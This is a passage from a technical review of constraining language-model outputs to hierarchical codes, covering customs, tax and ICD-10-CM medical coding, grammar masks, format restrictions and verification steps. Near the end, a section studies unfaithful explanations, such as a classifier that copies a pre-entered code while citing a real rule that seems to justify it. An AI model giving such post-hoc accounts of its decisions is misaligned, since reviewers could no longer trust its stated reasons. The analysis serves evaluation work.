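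Calculating c exactly is impractical for long outputs such as computer programs, so researchers estimate it. Park and colleagues' method first treats every permitted token as safe, then lowers its estimate of c as repeated sampling reveals dead ends. On some tasks the method had barely improved after 2,000 samples. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict c from the current position in the grammar. With Mistral 7B, the simpler of their two main versions came at least as close as masking to the ideal distribution on 12 of 14 grammars for short formulas. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for repeated sampling. They did not test label trees.

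Another remedy is to train the model with the mask in place, so that it learns to put its probability on valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes how to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards complete outputs instead of single tokens.

Staying close to the model's own distribution does not always make the answer more accurate. Park and colleagues found that their method gave correct solutions 38% more often than masking on one set of programming problems but 73% less often on another. In a label tree, an invented code can also indicate the right category. If the model gave code 19 a probability of 54% because it had the right category, 1, but the wrong last digit, then 11 or 12 may be closer to the truth than 25. GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes in 2023 often had this pattern. A developer should therefore compare the methods on labelled examples from the actual tree.

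### Customs codes: the mask without training

The August 2026 study by Kim and colleagues is the most direct test of a trie on a real label tree. Its labels are the six international digits of customs codes, which form three levels with 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 subheadings. The inputs were 23,355 descriptions of goods in containers at the Port of Busan in South Korea. A typical description mixes the product's name with weights, brands and shipping terms.

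The researchers tested 11 open models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for a port to run on its own computers. Without a mask or training, the models often produced format and taxonomy hallucinations. The best model, Qwen-2.5-14B, got 31.45% of the codes right, and the average was 14.02%.

The table gives the percentage of six-digit codes that were correct. The "flat classifier" is the same language model with a conventional output layer that treats each code as a separate class.

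| Model | No mask, no training | Trie, no training | Flat classifier, trained | Trie, trained | Trie and hierarchy-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.45 | 34.51 | 30.72 | 69.09 | 69.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.77 | 31.32 | 38.69 | 70.11 | 71.61 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.28 | 1.54 | 29.76 | 66.41 | 67.05 |
| Phi-4-mini-3.8B | 11.58 | 0.34 | 27.36 | 59.32 | 60.86 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-7B | 7.51 | 1.33 | 22.86 | 57.35 | 59.39 |
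| Average of all 11 | 14.02 | 11.30 | 27.65 | 62.65 | 63.98 |

The trie made every output valid, but without training it lowered average accuracy. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 11.28% to 1.54%, so nearly all its answers were valid codes for the wrong goods.

With greedy choice, a mask should not spoil a correct answer if it permits every token the model would use to write a valid code. The trie in this study did not meet that condition, because it permitted only single digits, and LLaMA and Phi normally write numbers in chunks of up to three digits. They would write 391000, the code for silicones, as "391" and "000". The mask blocked those tokens, so the models had to choose among single digits to which they had given little probability. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) had already shown that a mismatch between a model's tokens and the units of a constraint can lower accuracy. The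 obvious remedy is to split each valid code with the model's own tokeniser before building the trie, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

DeepSeek-Distill-7B does write single digits, but its makers trained it to reason before answering. The mask forced the model to output a digit immediately, so it could not reason first.

The six Qwen and Gemma models, which write numbers one digit at a time and answer directly, all gained from the trie. Gemma-2-9B gained 9.6 percentage points and the other five between 0.4 and 3.1. The two largest models gained most. By contrast, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint that matched the target language helped the smaller Gemma-2-2B more than Qwen-2.5-32B. Small models may gain less from the trie because they have learned too few customs codes to produce the right one, even after a program has removed the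 invalid ones.

### What training added

Fine-tuning with the trie raised average accuracy to 62.65% and repaired the LLaMA, Phi and DeepSeek models. Kim and colleagues credit the trie for much of this, since the flat classifier reached only 27.65% on the same data. But the two methods also differ in how they learn codes. The trie model predicts a code digit by digit, so it can learn about a chapter from all the goods in it, while the flat classifier has to learn each code separately, and 1,576 of the 2,012 codes in the data occurred fewer than ten times.

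An older type of neural network that predicts the chapter, heading and subheading in turn got 57.05% right without a large language model. This suggests that dividing the code into parts accounts for most of the difference. The researchers would have needed a model trained to write digits without the mask to isolate the mask's effect. Such a model might rarely invent codes anyway, just as eBay's fine-tuned models rarely invented topics.

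The study better isolates the effect of hierarchy-aware training. For each chapter and heading, the program learns a vector that represents its typical goods. Training pulls the model's representation of a description towards the vectors of the correct chapter and heading and away from those of others. It also keeps each heading's vector close to its chapter's vector. Hierarchy-aware training raised average accuracy by 0.57 percentage points for chapters, 0.98 for headings and 1.33 for full codes. The gains are small, but all 11 models improved on full codes.

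Terminals do not receive customs codes, so Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reference labels. The scores therefore measure agreement with Gemini, including its guesses. One description, "PIRELLI BRAND TYRES", did not name a type of vehicle. Gemini inferred from the brand that the tyres were for passenger cars, so the trained model's choice of another type counted as an error.

### Using the probabilities to stop early

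For the Pirelli tyres, the trained model's confidence dropped where the description lacked detail. It gave each of the first four digits, which identify new rubber tyres, a probability of at least 0.99, but it gave the fifth, which depends on the vehicle, only 0.33. A program could stop at that drop and return only the four-digit heading, which would prevent over-specification.

Kim and colleagues tried this on the whole test set with Gemma-2-9B. With a threshold of 0.6, the program shortened 21.8% of the codes. In 508 cases it removed a wrong ending from a correct beginning, and in 360 it removed a correct ending. With a threshold of 0.9, it removed more correct endings (1,413) than wrong ones (869). The researchers compared thresholds on the test set, so the best one may do slightly worse on new data.

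A program that uses these probabilities has to check every digit, not just the last. For a silicone fluid that the description identified only by its trade name, the model gave the second digit a probability of only 0.50 and chose the wrong chapter. It then gave every later digit at least 0.97. Each of these probabilities is conditional on the digits already chosen, so a high value later in the code doesn't show that the chapter is right.

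Rescaling can also inflate confidence. In the example with three valid codes, the second digit of code 11 has a probability of 0.06 before rescaling and 0.60 after. A program could record how much probability the mask removed at each step, here 90%, and send cases where it removed a large share to a person. That would preserve some of the warning that an invalid code gives when there is no mask. Kim and colleagues measured confidence only after rescaling.

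The mask did not slow prediction on the one consumer graphics card tested. Each prediction took 0.335 seconds with the trie and 0.358 seconds without it. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B took about two and a half hours.

### Restricting a tax code level by level

*Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction* (Nath, Wadhwa and Perez, 2025) describes a similar system at Dell that assigns Indian tax codes to products and services. A product code has eight digits in four levels. The system picks the most likely chapter, then the most likely heading in that chapter, and so on through the remaining levels.

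Dell's engineers avoided the mismatch between tokens and digits by adding a special token for each part of a code. The code 84713010 becomes four tokens, for chapter 84, heading 71, subheading 30 and tariff item 10. They fine-tuned T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, on about 100,000 descriptions. They tested it on 16,000 records with codes from tax and procurement experts and macro-averaged the scores.

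| Model | Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | Level by level | 70% | 61% | 65% |
| DistilGPT-2 | Level by level | 66% | 60% | 62% |
| BERT | Flat classifier | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| Simple neural network | Flat classifier | 20% | 23% | 22% |

All four methods can output only classes on the list, so validity cannot explain the differences between them. Without the special tokens, T5-small's precision was 67% instead of 70%, and its recall was the same. Nath and colleagues did not test the models without the restriction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Always taking the most likely chapter can also cause the distortion in the example above.

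The engineers merged all codes with fewer than 100 training records into a single class. When the system chooses that class, a person still has to find the actual code.

### Restricting the steps of an argument

A trie can also hold chains of facts. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, used one to make a model's reasoning follow a knowledge graph. Their system answers questions in four stages:

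1. A program finds every path of up to two links from the people or things in the question, such as "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile".
2. It writes the paths as text, splits them with the model's own tokeniser and stores them in a trie.
3. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B writes ten paths under the mask, using beam search. After each path the mask switches off, and the model writes a possible answer.
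4. A general model, such as GPT-4o mini, reads the ten paths and answers and gives the final answer.

The mask therefore restricts the reasoning path directly, but it restricts the answer only through that path. On a set of complex questions, every path behind a correct answer was in the graph with the mask, compared with 48.1% without it. The share of questions answered correctly barely changed. Without the mask, the model often gave a correct answer with a false reason. For example, it correctly said that Russell was from Mobile after writing a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa.

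Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it is in the graph. Requiring this rules out invented paths, but it does not show that the path produced the answer. A path in the graph can also be weak support for the answer. When asked who a man's wife was, the system followed a path from him to his child and then to the child's other parent. The answer was right, but the path did not show that the two were married, since people can have a child without being married.

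As with customs codes, the mask worked well only with a fine-tuned model. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths without fine-tuning, the system found a correct answer to 28% of a set of simpler questions, compared with 93% after fine-tuning.

The method is less useful in a pure tree, where each leaf has only one path and a program can fill it in from the code. Restricting the path adds information only where several paths lead to the same label, as they can in a graph.

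### Do format restrictions make models reason worse?

Developers usually want more than a label, for example a JSON record with a code, a reason and a quote. Some researchers have found that requiring such a format makes models less accurate. The dispute over this began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku and found that restricting the format often lowered scores on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

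Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reason, so it could not work through the problem before answering. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, improved markedly at choosing among 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduces selection mistakes.

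*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the mask and the request for a format separately. In six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The losses were most consistent in competition mathematics and least consistent in multiple-choice science questions. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing from the request. But when a mask enforced XML, another data format, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. This did not happen with JSON.

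Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems. The test conditions probably explain the contradiction with Lee and colleagues. Fan's format required the model to fill in many fields, and many of its answers were cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, lost 28 points even with a much higher limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than one. Fan concludes that a format does harm when the task is already near the limit of a model's ability.

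Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles. Fan also used multiple-choice questions with ten options, which are closer to choosing a label. On these questions, JSON made little difference to Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (gains of 1.3 and 2.3 points) but lowered the scores of GPT-4o by 10.7 points and GPT-4o mini by 19.3. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constraints that encode what is correct and not only how to present it, and a trie of valid labels is partly such a constraint. The risk therefore appears small for a simple label and a recent model, but greater for a weak model or for a task such as finding the main diagnosis in a long record.

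### Reasoning first and restricting only the label

The usual solution is to let the model reason without restrictions and apply the mask only when it generates the label. A developer can do this in one response, using a marker that triggers the mask, or in two, by prompting the model again to convert its first answer into the required form.

Lee and colleagues found that using two prompts significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. This method uses roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning before answering recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

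Forcing the model to respond through a function call, a common way to connect it to other software, can instead lower its accuracy. GPT-4o mini then wrote only the contents of the required fields, with no reasoning, and its accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell from 60% to 10%. When the function call was optional, it scored 57%.

Letting the model reason before it answers does not remove the distortion that masking causes. If the reasoning ends with "so the code is J01.5", which is not a valid code, the model will give the digit 5 nearly all the probability after "J01.". The mask blocks that digit, so the next one is chosen from digits the model considered very unlikely. The output may then be J01.4, even though the reasoning argued for a different code. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the model to end its reasoning with a description in words, such as "acute sinusitis,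 sinus not specified", and by building the trie from the official descriptions.

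## Does checking a proposed label against the tree remove errors?

Constrained decoding rules out invalid labels, but the model can still choose a valid label that is wrong. A developer can instead let the model propose labels freely and then have it check each one against its official description and rules. In tests on medical codes, such checks have removed many wrong codes and few right ones, but they have done poorly at adding codes that the first answer missed.

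### How RAG-Coding checks a code

In May 2026, Gan and colleagues, working at the software company Oracle, described RAG-Coding, a system that assigns ICD-10-CM codes to hospital notes. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the note and lists codes, each with a word-for-word quote that supports it. The prompt includes the two most similar notes from a training set, with their correct codes.
2. A program fetches the entries for the proposed codes from a knowledge graph of the official code list. The entries contain each code's description, ancestors, synonyms, exclusions and required companion codes. The model reads them alongside the note and keeps the codes that fit.
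3. The model goes through the table of contents of the official coding guidelines, which run to more than 100 pages, and picks the sections that concern each remaining code. It then condenses them into a short list of rules for that code.
4. The model compares the note with these rules and keeps, removes or replaces each code. If it has no rules for a code, it keeps the code.

The graph is the tree of codes plus the cross-links in its notes. For example, it links I12.9 to its ancestor I12 and to the synonym "Hypertensive renal disease NOS" (not otherwise specified).

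One patient in the study had both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, and the model proposed I10, the code for ordinary high blood pressure. The code exists and the note mentions the condition, so looking up the code or finding a supporting quote would not expose the error. But the current American rules, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), require category I12 when a patient has both conditions, unless the doctor has indicated that they are unrelated. Coders also add a second code for the stage of the kidney disease. RAG-Coding's final step replaced I10 with I12.9, hypertensive chronic kidney disease. I10 had passed the graph check, so the correction depended on the guidelines.

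The guidelines and the tree sometimes conflict. *Ask the Editor* (2026), an AHA Coding Clinic advice column for coders, includes a question about a patient with stage 3b kidney disease whose high blood pressure is due to diabetes. Under the guidelines, coders presume a link between the blood pressure and the kidney disease, which points to I12. But under the tree's exclusion note at I12, high blood pressure with another cause belongs in I15, and coders can't use the two categories together. A model that read only the guidelines or only the tree would have no evidence of the conflict.

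### The official text or the second look?

To test whether a second look alone could improve the codes, Gan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own proposals from memory, without the graph or the guidelines. They used the test records from MDACE, a collection of American intensive care records with codes from professional coders. These test records cover 61 hospital stays.

| GPT-4.1's codes | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Wrong codes per 100 reference codes |
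|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 105 |
| After one review from memory | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 98 |
| After two reviews from memory | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 98 |
| After the graph check | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 73 |
| After the graph and guideline checks | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 59 |

The last column is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, multiplied by 100. The two grounded checks together removed about 44% of the wrong codes and left recall unchanged. Reviewing from memory removed about 6%, and a second review from memory brought no further improvement. The improvement therefore came from the official text rather than the extra review.

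How much each step contributes is less certain. The full system with GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 in the main comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. The total gain of 0.10 is well beyond that variation, but the guideline check's gain of 0.04 is close to it.

Self-review has had mixed results on other tasks. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that judged their own answers spoiled more correct answers than they fixed incorrect ones, unless the researchers added a safeguard based on confidence. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), self-correction improved benchmark results with or without outside sources, but the gains were steadier with outside sources.

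In *Code Like Humans*, Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that the official text helps. They gave a model a note and a list that mixed the correct codes with similar wrong ones. Adding short descriptions to the codes improved the model's choices, and adding the guidelines for the relevant chapter improved them further. The guidelines helped most when the list was long.

Gan and colleagues also argue that a graph and short summaries work better than raw text. Their control does not test this, because it removed the knowledge altogether. A fairer test would give the same model the same entries and guidelines in plain text.

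### RAG-Coding compared with other systems

The comparison with Code Like Humans, a system by Motzfeldt and colleagues, comes closest to such a test. The system uses the guidelines and the notes in the code list as plain text, and it follows the procedure that Britain's National Health Service teaches its coders. The model picks out phrases that may need a code, looks them up in the official alphabetical index, checks the candidate codes against the chapter guidelines, and then resolves conflicts between codes.

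Gan and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-5 on the same records. They also ran Boyle and colleagues' tree search and MedCodER, which combines codes from the model's memory with codes from a similarity search and then ranks them. All four methods could assign any ICD-10-CM code.

| Method, with GPT-5 | Precision (micro) | Recall (micro) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
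| MedCodER | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Code Like Humans | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| RAG-Coding | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

RAG-Coding also had the highest micro-F1 with each of the four other models tested, by 3 to 13 points. Still, more than half of the codes it assigned with GPT-5 did not match the reference labels.

RAG-Coding's lead over Code Like Humans may come partly from better proposals. With GPT-4.1, its unchecked proposals already scored 0.41, about the same as the final output of Code Like Humans (0.40). The model made those proposals with two worked examples from similar notes in its prompt. On a separate validation set, adding the examples alone raised the proposals' F1 from 0.38 to 0.44.

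Code Like Humans may also have been at a disadvantage with some models. Motzfeldt and colleagues designed it for models that reason before they answer, and reported a micro-F1 of 0.43 with Qwen3-235B choosing from about 1,000 codes. Gan and colleagues got 0.35 with a version of Qwen3 that answers directly and has to consider the full list of codes. The comparison in the table is fairer because GPT-5 reasons first.

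In Motzfeldt and colleagues' own test, precision rose from 0.27 after the index lookup to 0.36 at the end, but recall fell from 0.53 to 0.46, so their checks discarded some correct codes along with the wrong ones. By contrast, RAG-Coding's recall with GPT-4.1 stayed level.

### Old labels and updated labels

The coders who labelled MDACE followed rules from before 2022. A system that reads the current rules could be marked wrong for following them, so Gan and colleagues had a certified coder relabel the test records under the April 2025 guidelines. The resulting dataset, MDACE-2025, also includes the order of the codes and explanations for some of the harder decisions.

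The new labels differ considerably from the old ones. The average number of codes per stay rose from 11.1 to 14.8, largely because the coder added codes for symptoms and for circumstances such as past illnesses and allergies. Krippendorff's alpha between the old and new diagnosis codes was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These labels can be used to test whether a system can adapt to new rules without retraining. RAG-Coding received the 2025 code list and guidelines. PLM-ICD, the conventional classifier, was trained on older records and could not account for the change. The table gives micro-F1 for only the roughly 16,000 codes that PLM-ICD can assign, to make the systems easier to compare.

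| System | Original labels | 2025 labels |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| RAG-Coding, GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| RAG-Coding, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RAG-Coding, Qwen3 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With GPT-5, RAG-Coding was about level with PLM-ICD on the old labels and 8 points ahead on the new ones. Gan and colleagues take this as evidence that a system with up-to-date sources adapts to new rules. But with the other four models, RAG-Coding had the same sources and scored 4 to 7 points lower on the new labels than on the old ones. PLM-ICD dropped 5 points but still scored higher than all four on the new labels. Evidently the model had to be able to apply the current rules as well as access them.

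Some codes changed in the new labels because the rules did, and others probably changed because a different person, working alone, recorded more of each patient's history. These two effects are hard to separate. Every method's precision rose on the new labels because some codes that had counted as wrong were now correct. Recall fell because there were more codes to find, dropping from 0.53 to 0.39 for PLM-ICD and from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4.1.

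PLM-ICD had its own advantage because its training and test records came from the same hospital's intensive care units. It might do worse elsewhere. RAG-Coding relies on that hospital only for its worked examples.

### Why removing codes works better than adding them

To see what each check did, Gan and colleagues went through RAG-Coding's intermediate output for 20 samples, again with GPT-4.1.

| Change | Graph check: correct / total | Guideline check: correct / total |
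|---|---|---|
| Removed a code | 39 / 43 | 17 / 19 |
| Added a code | none made | 2 / 10 |
| Replaced a code | none made | 2 / 2 |

Of the 39 codes that the graph check correctly removed, 13 were symptoms that another assigned diagnosis explained. Another 13 had the wrong detail, such as a clot in the leg when the note described one in the arm. Eight contradicted the note outright, including a code for sepsis due to *Serratia* bacteria in a patient infected with *Klebsiella*. The last five were diagnoses that no doctor had recorded and that the model had inferred from test results, such as anaemia from a haemoglobin value.

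The four mistaken removals were nicotine dependence, type 2 diabetes, depression and osteoarthritis. Each was a real condition that the note mentioned only once or twice, usually in the medical history. The graph contained no evidence against these codes. Gan and colleagues suspect that the model missed brief mentions in long notes.

Most of the codes the guideline check added were wrong, and six of the eight errors were over-specification. Under the guidelines, coders should prefer a specific code when the record supports one, but the model chose specific codes that the record did not support. Grounding can therefore cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent if the model misapplies a rule. The two correct additions followed an explicit rule that severe sepsis needs one code for the infection and another for its severity.

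The prompts partly explain the pattern. Gan and colleagues describe the graph check as a way to find missing companion codes as well as wrong ones, but its prompt has the model select from the list it receives, so the lack of added codes is unsurprising. The prompt for the guideline check gives the model the options to retain, remove or replace codes, but the model also added some.

Removing codes was also easier than adding them. The proposals in this sample had a precision of only 0.27, so deleting 43 of them at random would have been right about 31 times, while a code added at random from a list of 70,000 would almost never be right. The graph check's 43 deletions were right 39 times, but it still left roughly two-thirds of the wrong codes in place.

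The effect on F1 shows how accurate an addition needs to be. F1 equals 2 × right codes / (assigned codes + reference codes). A new code adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. Adding a code therefore raises F1, on average, only if:

chance that the code is right > current F1 / 2

At an F1 of 0.5, adding a code helps if its chance of being right is above 25%, and removing one helps if the chance is lower. About 10% of the codes that the two checks removed were right, so removing them helped. Of the codes they added, 20% were right, so the additions probably did slight harm.

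Twenty samples are too few to estimate these rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the additions is about 3% to 56%, so they may have been worthwhile. The interval for the graph check's removals is 78% to 97%, which does not overlap with the interval for the additions. A hospital may also want a different threshold from the one F1 implies. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* points out that a human coder can delete an unnecessary code more easily than notice a missing one.

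### Ways to add codes more safely

*KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, using GPT-4o, that lets the checking model add a code only where an explicit rule calls for it. The system turns each condition in a note into a search query, follows several branches of the tree at once to find candidate codes, and has the model verify the best 50 or so in a single prompt. The model may accept only codes from that list, except that the program also offers a combined code when the tree's rules merge several conditions into one code and all the component codes are among the candidates.

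On the discharge summaries in MDACE, 30 of the 541 reference codes depended on such rules or on rules about companion codes. KREL found 20 of them, Code Like Humans found 3, and GPT-4o found 6 when it answered from memory several times and the program combined its answers. Of the 13 combined codes, KREL found 8 and the other two methods found 1 each. Chen and colleagues did not report how many combined codes KREL added wrongly, so the accuracy of its additions is unknown.

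Removing the rules lowered micro-F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49, because so few codes depended on them. Verification had a much larger effect. It cut the average number of candidates per note from 49 to about 10 and raised precision from 0.11 to 0.48. Recall fell from 0.62 to 0.53, because the check also removed about one in seven of the correct codes among the candidates.

KREL scored 0.51, higher than the 0.45 that RAG-Coding reached with GPT-4o. However, Chen and colleagues used only the discharge summaries, while Gan and colleagues used all the notes from each stay, so the scores do not show which method is better.

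A check can't recover a code that never becomes a candidate. In the September 2026 tests in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Code Like Humans with Claude Opus 4.6 had the best F1 of any system on rare codes (0.56). But on codes for injuries and their causes, its F1 was never above 0.03, because its index lookup did not find the codes for the cause and place of an accident. The same model scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on these codes when it could go back and search again at any point.

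Giving a model a list of proposed codes to check can lead it to search less. When Claude Opus 4.6 started from PLM-ICD's suggestions, its F1 on rare codes fell, and it spent more of its effort verifying the suggestions and less searching the index. GPT-5.2, which had searched less thoroughly on its own, did better on rare codes with the suggestions. The suggestions did not help either model with codes that needed several linked steps, such as those for injuries.

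### A cheaper check among neighbouring codes

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, an October 2025 study from Amazon, argues that many wrong codes are close to the correct one in the tree, and that good prompts, a little fine-tuning and a simple verification step can correct them without a compute-heavy search. The researchers had experts label 207 notes from outpatient visits and tested the methods on 120 of them.

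One study measured near misses by relaxing the definition of a correct code. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 43.0 out of 100 for exact codes. Its F1 rose to 49.6 when codes only had to match down to one level above the leaf, and to 53.8 at two levels above. These near misses made up about a fifth of the model's shortfall from a perfect score. The other errors were further away in the tree, or were codes that the model should not have assigned at all.

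Detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step raised the score of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6, but lowered the score of the smaller Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6 to 27.2.

Fine-tuning on only 67 notes raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 40.6 to 56.9 when the model was trained to write each code followed by its description. When it was trained to write the codes alone, its score fell from 32.7 to zero. With so few training notes, the choice of output format seems to matter a lot.

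In the verification step, a program looks up each proposed code's siblings, its cousins (codes with the same grandparent) and related codes from the index. A second model then reads the note and picks the best description from this list. In one case, it changed M25.561 (pain in the right knee) to M25.562 (pain in the left knee). It also replaced the mistaken lead-level code, R78.71, with R78.9 (unspecified abnormal substance in the blood), which was closer to the correct R79.9 but still wrong.

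The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the checking. When the correct code was on the list and the model saw only the descriptions, it picked that code 82% of the time. It did slightly worse when it also saw the codes, or when the prompt asked it to reason first. The table shows F1 for the complete process. "Perfect check" means that the program always picked the correct code if it was on the list.

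| Source of the proposals | Before the check | After the check | Perfect check | Checker accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 | 85% |

The check helped the two weaker sources of proposals and did almost nothing for the two stronger ones. Judging by the last column, this is probably because a checker that is right 82% of the time also replaces some codes that were already correct. As with retrieval, the final score is roughly the ceiling (here, the perfect score) times the checker's accuracy, so the check helps only if that accuracy is greater than the original score divided by the perfect score. At 82%, the checker was accurate enough for PLM-ICD and Claude 3 Haiku, but not quite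 for the other two. This calculation is approximate because F1 is not a simple share of correct codes.

The study reports that Claude 3 Haiku improved by up to 16 points, from 41.6 to 57.6. Fine-tuning accounts for 15.3 of those points and verification for 0.7. Without fine-tuning, verification added 5.6 points, but some of that gain may have come from the checker being a stronger model rather than from the tree.

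The check also swaps each code for a related one without removing any. It therefore can't correct the models' tendency to code symptoms whose cause they have already coded, since swapping a superfluous code for a neighbour only produces another superfluous code or, by luck, a useful one. RAG-Coding's checks, by contrast, made most of their gains by deleting codes.

The researchers did not run a search-based system on their notes, so they did not show that their methods can replace one. RAG-Coding's costs also weaken the case for doing without the guidelines. With GPT-4.1, it cost $0.25 per hospital stay, about two-thirds of which went to summarising the guidelines. A hospital can reuse the summaries until the rules change, which would cut the cost to about $0.08.

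## Do the reasons a grounded classifier gives become more truthful?

RAG-Coding attaches a quote from the patient's record to each code, and ToT-ICD attaches a quote and a rule to each move down the tree. These reasons are easier to check than ones a model writes from memory. But a reviewer who confirms that a rule is real and fits the patient still doesn't know whether the model used it. No one appears to have published a test of this for a classifier grounded in a tree, so the best evidence comes from related tasks.

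### Three tests of a stated reason

Suppose a doctor writes only "rhinitis" on a form where a receptionist has already entered the code J31.0. The classifier outputs J31.0 and explains that ICD-10 assigns rhinitis to this code when the doctor does not specify a type.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Does the cited node exist, and does it contain this rule? | Pass |
| Input | Does the record support applying the rule? | Pass, because the doctor named no type |
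| Cause | Did the rule produce the decision? | Fail, if the model copied the receptionist's code |

A reader can't detect this failure from the explanation alone. To detect it, a developer could delete the receptionist's entry and run the classifier again. If the answer changes to J00 while the rule is still in the prompt, the entry determined the original code, not the rule. If the receptionist enters a wrong code for the next patient, the classifier may copy that too and cite a real rule that seems to justify it.

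A program can do the tree test with a lookup, but the input test needs a person or a second model, because a genuine quote may still not support the claim. The cause test requires rerunning the classifier with something changed.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation similarly. The system must have retrieved the document, and the document must support the statement and have causally affected it. Their example is a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output looks the same whether the model took the fact from the document or produced it from its training and then found a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalisation. A classifier also needs the input test because a real rule may not apply to the patient.

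### What a path through the tree proves

Some systems present the path to a label as its explanation, for example "respiratory diseases, then acute upper respiratory infections, then J00". How well the path reflects the way the system chose the label depends on when the system produced the path.

If the model chooses the label first and writes the path afterwards, the path doesn't show how the model chose the label, because the path for J00 would be the same if the model had picked the code at random.

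If a program makes the model choose branch by branch, its log is a true record of the route. The model could not have reached J00 without opening the respiratory chapter, because the program displays J00 only after that chapter is opened. But the log does not record why the model opened it. Boyle and colleagues' search and ToT-ICD both request a reason at each step. These reasons are still text that the model wrote about itself, so they need the same three tests as any other explanation it gives. ToT-ICD's requirement to cite evidence had no clear effect on over-specification.

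Look-ahead makes the route harder to interpret. ToT-ICD's program shows the model the three closest leaves before it picks a branch. The model may choose a chapter because it recognised a leaf in that chapter, even though the log looks like a narrowing from broad to specific.

A model can also write the path first and then the label. The path can then influence the label, because the model reads its own earlier words, but it doesn't have to. When Luo and colleagues restricted a model to paths that exist in a knowledge graph, false paths disappeared but the share of correct answers barely changed. Many of the false paths evidently had little effect on the answers. One way to test whether an answer depends on the reasoning is to alter the reasoning partway through and let the model continue. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting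 the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

### A customs system that quotes its rules

The May 2026 customs system by Zhang and colleagues is one of the most thorough attempts to build reasons into a tree-based classifier. Before it classifies anything, a program divides the notes in the Chinese tariff into clauses that include goods in a chapter, exclude them or set priorities. The system then follows six fixed stages:

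1. The model extracts the product's material, form, function and intended use.
2. A search by words and embeddings fetches about 40 four-digit headings.
3. The model cuts these to about ten, reading only the text of the headings.
4. The program adds the relevant section and chapter notes. The model ranks the headings again and may demote one because of a single exclusion. Three remain.
5. The model chooses among the six-digit subheadings.
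6. The model outputs its top three codes with points for and against, the general rules it applied, and word-for-word quotes from the notes.

One product was a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. A model without the notes often picks 3926.90, a catch-all category for plastic articles. The system picked 3919.90 because heading 3919 names self-adhesive plastic film, and the general rules put a specific heading ahead of a catch-all one.

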